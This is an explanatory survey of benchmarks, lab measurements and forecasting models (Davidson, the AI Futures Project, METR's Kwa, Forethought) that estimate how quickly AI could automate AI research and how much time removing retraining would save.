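PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark by Ben Rank and colleagues, tests whether an agent can do post-training by itself. The agent receives a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. It has to find or write training data, choose a method, run the training and submit the best model it can. Pairing each of the four base models with each of the seven target tests gives 28 tasks.

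*TrainExplorer* (2026), from a Chinese team that includes researchers at Alibaba, describes a group of agents that first searches a library of more than 300 papers for promising methods. In each experiment, it then changes either the data or the training method, but not both, so it can tell which change helped. TrainExplorer had the highest average score among the agents the team compared. An ordinary coding agent with the same language model, GLM-5.2, usually kept adjusting its first idea. It changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 9% of the time, compared with 38% for TrainExplorer.

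| Who did the post-training | Using software tools | School maths | Open-ended requests | Weighted average, all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Coding agent with GLM-5.2 | 47.9 | 72.7 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| Coding agent with GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 69.5 | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | 85.0 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 51.1 |

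In ten hours, TrainExplorer achieved 72% of the improvement that the developers got from their own post-training. The comparison is unfair to both sides because the developers had far more time and computing power but had to make one general-purpose model, while the agents made a separate model for each test. TrainExplorer also picked its final models by their scores during the search, which may slightly inflate its results.

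The agents did best on tool use, where a program can check the format of an answer, and worst compared with the developers on open-ended requests and competition maths. A lab might therefore already use agents to produce quick, specialised versions of a model. But every agent gets ten hours, so the benchmark measures the quality of the result, not the time saved. The TrainExplorer team acknowledges that the benchmark also can't show whether the approach works for general post-training of a large model.

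### How much faster Anthropic's researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

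People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which software developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's staff are more used to them, but the poll is still weak evidence.

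Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research as a whole. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of the assumptions. The simplest version supposes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else:

researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much

The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. If it substitutes poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers would move time from coding to the other work, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Their total output would rise 2.75-fold. If it substitutes well (an elasticity of 2), they would spend most of their time coding and would need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code, and their total output would rise 2.91-fold.

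The whole lab speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. To estimate by how much, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress equals researchers' output to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Applying it to several of Kwa's estimates gives:

| Assumption about the extra code | Researchers' output | Overall pace with the same chips |
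|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| AI speeds up the most critical code less | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The last row may still be too high if staff are writing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as elaborate charts for minor checks. But every row is based on the assumption that AI helps only with code, which is probably too pessimistic. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents had raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two.

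Anthropic's use of AI has grown since. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated each kind of work was. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work fully autonomously. The index doesn't directly measure speed, and Claude's ratings of its own contribution aren't ideal evidence.

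METR then examined Anthropic's internal evidence and judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check how fast the work has become, though. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

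OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The announcement is about what the system can do, and a lab can have such a system without knowing how much sooner its next model will be ready.

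### Chips, staff and smaller steps

More chips are the most serious alternative explanation for faster progress. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. In the formula above, that raises the pace of progress 1.6-fold each year (3^0.45), about as much as coding agents had raised it in total by mid-2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026. Google's models would probably have improved quickly even if its researchers had used no AI tools.

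A single impressive model is poor evidence that AI research has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warns that one such jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the lab couldn't repeat. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. An earlier acceleration supports this caution, because something other than coding agents must have started it. Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024, about a year before the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic began to rise.

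Growing labs also hire more people, which can shorten the time between models without any automation. Anthropic's figures for code adjust for this because they are averages per contributor, but release dates don't. Labs can also release models more often by making each one a smaller improvement on the last. Development can also speed up without shortening the time between models. For example, a lab whose research goes 1.5 times as fast might keep its yearly schedule and make each new model better.

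With better records, researchers could separate these causes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside labs. Among other measures, it proposes tracking how labs divide their research spending between capital, such as computing, and people. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that, for now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

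### Which stages are shorter, and whether the gains compound

The evidence that automation saves time is strongest for writing and debugging code. When tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic were crashing after a routine upgrade, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. Experiments with a clear goal have also become faster to run. There is much less public evidence of time saved in ordinary post-training or in choosing what to work on. Among these cases, the only measured reduction in the time of a frontier lab's main training run is the 1% from AlphaEvolve.

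Newer models are better at parts of AI research. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.0, 27.2 and 36.2 on PostTrainBench. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

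Choosing the next step in a research project is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but they do show the kind of improvement that a feedback loop would require.

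None of these results shows that a better AI researcher made its own successor arrive sooner. To show this, a lab would have to publish the dates, chips and staff time behind at least three generations of models, and the later gaps would have to shrink by more than the extra chips and staff could explain. Flint might eventually provide a cleaner test than the large labs can, because Recursive is small and wants each model to improve the process that builds the next one, but it has released only one model so far.

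## How much faster would progress be without retraining?

Nobody can yet generate a frontier model's weights, so nobody has measured how much time doing so would save. The closest estimate comes from a rough research note that Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought in March 2025. Davidson compared AI progress with and without retraining to see whether the need to train each new model from scratch would stop progress from accelerating once AI did all the research. The note isn't about weight generation, but a generator that instantly produced finished weights would remove the same delay, so the comparison is a reasonable basis for a rough estimate of its effect. Removing retraining would let the acceleration happen about 1.2 times as fast on Davidson's central assumptions, and about three times as fast if AI took over research suddenly, while training runs were still long.

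### A model of research that speeds itself up

Davidson uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this model, research improves technology, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let R be all the research that anyone has ever done on it. The model assumes that

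S is proportional to R^r

so each doubling of R produces r doublings of S. A 1% rise in R raises S by about r%, which means that the growth rate of S depends on how much each month's research adds to R in percentage terms. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a month's research is proportional to S. R itself is proportional to S^(1/r). Dividing one by the other gives

growth rate of S ∝ S / S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

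The S on top is the growing AI workforce. The S^(1/r) underneath is the growing pile of past research, which makes it harder for a month's work to add another 1%. If r is 1.5, the growth rate varies as the cube root of S, so software has to become eight times better, which takes three doublings, before the pace of progress doubles. In general, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace is

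N = r / (r − 1)

A low N means fast acceleration. Davidson's best guess for N is about 5 (r = 1.25), but N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. N rises steeply as r approaches 1, from 11 at r = 1.1 to 21 at r = 1.05.

Because each doubling takes less time than the one before, the model reaches infinity on a definite date. Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives

time to infinity = N × initial doubling time / ln 2

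With an N of 3 and an initial doubling time of 1.2 months, this is 3 × 1.2 / 0.693, or about 5 months, which is also what Davidson's spreadsheet gives. The match is only rough, because Davidson measures the doubling time with the number of AI researchers held fixed, and adjusting for that would bring the formula's answer closer to 4 months. No real software becomes infinitely good, but with an N of 3, software is already 1,000 times better after 90% of that time, so the date is a fair guide to when most of the progress would happen.

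Eth and Davidson use this kind of model partly because it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. They also note that the costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, falling by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. But they admit that most of this evidence is indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn their whole analysis.

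### Why retraining adds one doubling

Davidson first assumes that better software makes the AI researchers more productive as soon as they find it. Davidson then adds a second step to the cycle, in which the company has to train a new model before it benefits. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company has to double the speed of the research and halve the length of the training run.

If N is 5, five software doublings halve the time research takes. The company can use a sixth to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of training a better one. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and the whole acceleration takes about 20% longer.

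The same argument turns an N of 1 into 2. An N of 1 is the most extreme case the model allows, since it means that improvements never get harder to find. Retraining would make that acceleration take twice as long. The table applies Davidson's argument to other values of r:

| r | N without retraining | N with retraining | Extra time caused by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | 20% |
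| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| No diminishing returns | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Instant weights would therefore help most if progress were already accelerating very quickly. If it were accelerating more slowly, most of the company's software gains would go toward overcoming diminishing returns, and one extra doubling would make little difference.

Adding 1 to N has the same effect as replacing r with 2 − 1/r. For example, an r of 1.5 becomes 1.33. Whenever r is above 1, the new value is too, so by this argument retraining can slow an acceleration but never prevent one. Eth and Davidson are less certain, because they think a company might not be able to keep shortening its training runs while keeping r above 1.

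### What happens if the first run takes 100 days

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models, one with retraining and one without. Both begin when a company has just trained an AI system that can do all of the company's research. The training run took 100 days and 10^29 operations, about 1,000 times as many as the largest runs of early 2025. At that point, AI software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was when Davidson wrote.

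In the version with retraining, the company uses half of its chips to look for better algorithms and the other half to go on training the model. The AI researchers become more productive in proportion to the model's total training, counted in effective operations. An operation that uses better algorithms counts for more. By day 60, each new operation is worth four of the original ones. But the model's total has only reached 1.6 times its starting value, because the original 100 days still make up most of it. The total is 2.5 times its starting value by day 100 and 13 times by day 200. (Davidson's text gives a 100-fold increase by day 200, but the 13-fold figure in the accompanying table fits the rest of the model.)

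In the version without retraining, every improvement makes the AI researchers more productive immediately. These are the times each version takes to reach infinity, in months:

| N | r | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

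Retraining makes the acceleration take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. If N is 3, getting weights instantly would save 11 months with the 100-day run and 5 months with the 30-day run.

These delays are much longer than the 33% that the doubling argument gives for an N of 3. Davidson attributes the difference to how long training runs are when the acceleration begins. The doubling argument assumes that automation is gradual and that the company keeps shortening its runs as research speeds up. By the time software is improving ten times as fast, the runs are already short and there is little time left to save. In the spreadsheets, research is already ten times as fast, but a training run still takes as long as it did in 2025. That could happen if AI suddenly became able to do all the research, before the company had a reason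 to shorten its runs. Eth and Davidson combine the two results into one range, in which retraining makes the period between full automation and superhuman AI 1 to 3 times as long.

Training runs don't seem to have become shorter since Davidson wrote. Outside estimates for the largest runs in late 2026 are 3 to 4 months, and Epoch AI's longer-term trend would put them above 5 months. This makes the 100-day figures more relevant than they might have seemed in 2025. But it isn't strong evidence that runs will stay long, because a company has much more reason to finish early when its model will be out of date within weeks.

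### Testing the assumptions

The doubling argument assumes that a company can turn an efficiency gain into a shorter run. That is easy if the better method needs half as many tokens, because the run then needs half as many training steps. It is harder if the gain reduces the computation in each step, since the steps still have to run one after another. The company can then save time only by giving each chip less work per step, so the chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging results. Suppose a 100-day run has a million steps, so each takes about 9 seconds. Ten halvings would cut the run to less than two and a half hours, but each step would have to finish in about 8 thousandths of a second. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an acceleration much more if training can't be parallelised well enough.

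Shorter runs also use less computing power in total, and some improvements help only in very large runs. A company might therefore have to give up more than one software doubling to halve its training time. Both problems would make the 20% figure an underestimate of the value of instant weights.

The speedup also depends on how the chips are split between training and research. Davidson describes the version without retraining as using all of the chips for research, but starts both versions with the same software doubling time. The table therefore seems to measure only the delay from retraining and to leave out the benefit of freeing the training chips. If training had used half of the chips and freeing them doubled the pace of research, the 5 months for an N of 3 would become 2.5, compared with 16 months with retraining, which is more than a sixfold difference. But this is a very generous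 estimate for a weight generator, which would need chips for its own training. Half is also a high share to give to training. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research computing in 2024, and freeing a tenth of the chips would give researchers only 11% more. But a company that used so few chips for continual training would wait much longer for its model to improve.

Davidson's spreadsheets leave out improvements that don't need a training run, such as better prompts, better tools and methods that let a model run on fewer chips. If these account for much of the progress, the real figure lies between the spreadsheets' estimates with and without retraining, and generating weights instantly would save less time. They may well do so. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run were worth a threefold increase in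 training compute per year, about the same as the 2.8-fold from better training algorithms. However, such improvements may run out if the underlying model never changes. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting the software around itself will probably find some gains at first and then stall.

Finally, "retraining" in the spreadsheet means continuing to train the same model, so none of the earlier work is lost. Ege Erdil made a version in which the company has to train each new model from scratch, but Forethought doesn't report its results. Davidson's own figures give some idea of the difference. A fresh run that began on day 60, with algorithms four times as efficient and half of the chips, would need 50 days just to match the original model:

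100 days / (4 × ½) = 50 days

By then, the continually trained model would have more than 2.5 times its original effective training. The disadvantage would shrink later, because the original run would become a small part of the total, only a thirteenth by day 200.

Erdil's version is probably more realistic for a new architecture, whose weights usually have to start from random values, as Olmo Hybrid's did. Instant weights would save the most time here, but new architectures are also what weight generators handle worst. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a similar problem for AI systems that do research. Today's models are good at working with the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI systems may be worse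 at working with it until they have produced some.

### If training can only get so short

Davidson's times to infinity depend on training runs eventually taking almost no time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what happens if training runs can't become that short. Its central quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build.

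Each trip around the loop improves AI by a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many trips. These fit into a finite period only if the generation time falls quickly enough. Eth and Davidson's shrinking training runs meet this condition because each takes 75% as long as the one before. But if the first trip takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the length of each trip approaches zero. If the generation time has any minimum, even a few hours, progress can never reach infinity in a finite time, no matter how much each trip achieves. The growth formula doesn't account for this because it treats improvement as continuous.

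Progress can still be fast. The paper describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up while the generation time is falling, becomes steady and very fast exponential growth once the generation time reaches its minimum, and levels off when AI approaches some limit on its ability.

Instant weights would be worth more if training runs could not be shortened below some minimum length. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest possible training run takes 10 days, the rest of the cycle takes at least 5, and each generation is twice as good as the last. AI could then double in ability every 15 days, or every 5 days with instant weights. Over 150 days, it would improve about 1,000-fold with training and about a billion-fold without it. The gap is so large because training is the slowest step and the company has no other way to shorten it. But if the other steps took at least 50 days,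 instant weights would only shorten the cycle from 60 days to 50.

How much instant weights would help therefore depends heavily on which step in the cycle reaches its minimum duration last, and nobody knows which will. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require the leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would also show whether runs are getting shorter as research speeds up, which Davidson's doubling argument requires.

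### When r is below 1

These results all assume that r is above 1. If r is below 1, the exponent 1 − 1/r is negative, so the growth rate falls as software improves. Removing retraining shortens each cycle but doesn't change the exponent, because improvements still get harder to find at the same rate.

In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, the first five software doublings take 300 days in total. If instant weights made everything twice as fast, those doublings would take 15, 20, 28, 37 and 50 days. Progress would start faster, but each doubling would still take 35% longer than the last.

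*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* applies the same logic to obstacles. If a shortage of good data makes every step take 50% longer, progress that would have accelerated still accelerates, but later. Similarly, a speedup that is the same at every step brings each improvement forward but doesn't make the next one easier to find.

Such a benefit could still be valuable. When r is below 1, software in this model eventually improves in proportion to time raised to the power r/(1 − r). A lab that works twice as fast gets as far in one year as it otherwise would in two, so its software would eventually be 2^(r/(1 − r)) times as good at any given date. That is twice as good if r is 0.5, and about five times as good if r is 0.7. If r is 0.9, it is about 500 times as good, because growth is almost exponential for a long time when r is that close to 1.

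Whether r is above 1 therefore matters more to the long-run outcome than whether companies have to retrain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the data behind the estimates are less reliable than most people realise. A limited supply of chips for experiments, or improvements that depend on ever-larger training runs, could reduce r to well below 1. Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing. That would halve r, from Davidson's central value of 1.25 to about 0.6. At that value, doubling the speed of the whole cycle would eventually make software about three times as good at any given date, but progress would keep slowing down.

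## What forecasting models assume about AI improving AI

Most forecasters represent AI software by a single number, the capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. A better architecture, a more efficient training method and a generator that produces a model's weights with little compute would all raise it. Using one number keeps the forecasting models simple, but it doesn't distinguish saving compute from saving time. A generator that used as much compute as training but finished in a day wouldn't raise the number, even though it would bring the next AI system forward by months.

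### Automating research task by task

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), starts by estimating how much compute it would have taken, with 2020 methods, to train an AI that could do any cognitive task. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can do only 20% of those tasks would take one ten-thousandth as much effective compute.

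AI helps close this gap. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the research on software and chips, which makes effective compute rise faster. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's central forecast is that AI will take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of jobs, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Automation raises economic output, some of that output pays for more chips, and the model divides the chips between training AI and running it.

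The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the dates these models produce. Davidson's original settings put human-level general AI in 2040, but updating them for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

Both models treat training as an amount of compute, which they multiply by software efficiency. AI-designed architectures would count as part of that efficiency, as would generated weights to the extent that they saved compute. Neither model's developers claim that it is a good guide to what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, when training time would matter most.

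### The AI Futures Model: coding, then research taste

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its newer model, released in December 2025, divides the process into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff. To estimate when one will arrive, the forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. They guess what time horizon an automated coder would require, then adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

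The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding speeds up this stage, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the speedup.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. Further gains in coding matter less and less at this stage, because experiments limit the pace of progress. Research taste matters more, since an AI with better taste learns more from each experiment.

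The forecasters held chips and coding ability fixed to test whether improvements in research taste alone could keep research accelerating. On their median settings, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations each doubling took less time. The full model can still produce rapid progress when the doublings don't get shorter, because it also lets the lab acquire more chips.

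With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Changing how a model represents AI improving AI can move its forecasts by years. The group's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, could forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model, on median settings, forecast December 2031. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely, as though improvements never got harder to find. Including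 the compute needed for experiments added roughly another year. The group says these corrections changed its views more than new evidence did.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 (mid-2032 in the December announcement) to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

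That last change shows how much these dates depend on judgement, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation. The AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods in its latest update, in August 2026. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates uplift, which is how many times faster a lab's software engineers work with AI.

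In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months, and the uplift at which coding is fully automated at 20. Then

time to automated coder = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The answer is surprisingly insensitive to how much AI helps now. With an uplift of only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months, about a year longer. Doubling the doubling time to 10 months would matter more, pushing the date to early 2030.

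The doubling time is hard to measure. The estimate rests partly on two surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures are hard to compare because the first is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is an average for a different model. Kokotajlo uses a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

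All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the settings for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. In August, the forecasts moved only slightly earlier overall. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

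The August update added a simulation of the leading AI model's training run, because a lab has to train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. This change, which bears directly on weight generation, made progress after the automated coder somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed for steps the model might still be missing by adding a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between an automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

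### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden start later in the process, when AI can already do all AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, and that the number of chips stays fixed. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

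Their simulation draws four numbers at random:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, the returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the returns to adding researchers in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each doubling of software then takes

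new doubling time = old doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With the median p of 0.3, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last. An r of 2.4 makes it 11% shorter, and an r of 0.6 makes it 15% longer. The value of r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits, where r reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, and progress begins to slow.

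The acceleration in the median case is therefore mild, and the forecast depends mostly on the size of the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and chips the other half. With no new chips, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of AI progress in one year. The assumed range of initial speed-ups gives a 60% chance of exceeding six, and a 17% chance of exceeding the factor of 20 needed for ten years of progress. These probabilities almost exactly match the published results, even though they leave out any later acceleration or slowdown. Over a full year, the simulations that speed up roughly offset those that slow down or reach a limit.

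Acceleration matters more for short bursts of progress. At a steady pace, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be about 21%, and fitting in ten years would be impossible. In the full simulation, the chance is about 40% for three years and 10% for ten.

The limits of software matter most for the largest gains. According to Forethought, making ten years of progress in one year probably requires that software start more than ten years of progress away from its limits, and that r stay high until software gets close to them. Making thirty years of progress in one year would need either enormous room for improvement or a completely new approach to AI. The estimate of how far away the limits are is partly a guess about how much more efficiently an ideal system could learn than a human does.

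The estimate of r isn't much more certain. It starts from the same image-recognition figure of 1.4 that Eth and Davidson used, and a series of adjustments raises it to 4 and then lowers it to 1.2. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the critical value of 1.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the lab has to shorten its training runs as research speeds up. The chance of more than three years of progress was 57% with this requirement and 56% without it, and the chance of more than ten years was 19% with it and 17% without it. Differences this small are probably noise. The requirement also has two opposite effects, since shorter runs limit the speedup, but a lab whose progress is slowing can lengthen its runs again, which reduces the slowdown.

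Instant weights could still be useful despite this result. The estimate of the initial speed-up already includes the time needed to train new models, so the variant changes only how the pace develops afterwards. A generator that removed training would raise the initial speed-up, and in this model, doubling that speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast.

The simulation doesn't distinguish between ways of improving software. It has no separate terms for architecture search, weight generation, pretraining or post-training.

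### METR's eight-number model

Thomas Kwa found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 adjustable numbers, too complicated and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing one of those assumptions could move the model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reduced the 33 numbers to eight. The note gives the median date for automating 99% of AI research as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

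The central equation is

growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is the amount of compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half of all tasks, there are twice as many people per remaining task, and if it can do 99%, there are 100 times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

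The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between about 4 and 70 times as much effective compute.

Kwa's model makes several deliberately cautious simplifications. It assumes that AI never automates the last few tasks and that work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another, and it doesn't measure research taste separately. These simplifications make the feedback loop weak. With α between about 0.1 and 0.35, automating 99% of research multiplies its output by only 1.6 to 5, compared with no automation. If chips and staff stopped growing, progress would slow over time for every combination of values Kwa considers.

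Most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, mainly because Kwa assumes that compute keeps growing quickly. METR's model therefore suggests that AI could become extremely powerful without a software intelligence explosion. The date depends most on β and on how much effective compute must grow to automate more tasks.

The forecasting model has no term for training time, architecture search or weight generation. In the forecast, a gain in software efficiency takes effect immediately, as if the lab never had to train a new AI model to use it.

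### What experts and forecasters expect

Most researchers who have thought about such loops consider them possible but disagree about when they might start and how fast they would go. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, mainly with researchers at frontier labs and universities. Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at coding first and then gradually take over research, similar to the stages in the AI Futures Model. Their predictions about what would happen after that diverged, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers from the labs.

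The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, partly by looking for researchers who had already written about self-improvement, so those who accepted may take the idea more seriously than most. Participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop were similarly divided over how likely such scenarios are.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute designed a survey for its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, around the idea that AI might speed up its own development. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the survey addressed this indirectly, by asking about coding ability, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end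 of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The problem set was small, but the institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on earlier tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey of the panel. The questions covered when human-level general AI would arrive, how METR's time horizon would change in the near term, and what might enable or block general AI. The survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

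Forecasting platforms give earlier dates for human-level AI than academics do. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combination of questions on Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2030. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so someone could expect human-level AI by 2030 because of more chips, without expecting AI to speed up its own development much.

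### Which disagreements faster model creation would affect

| Model | How AI speeds up research | Central forecast | How training enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Takes over a growing share of tasks | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of tasks | As an amount of compute |
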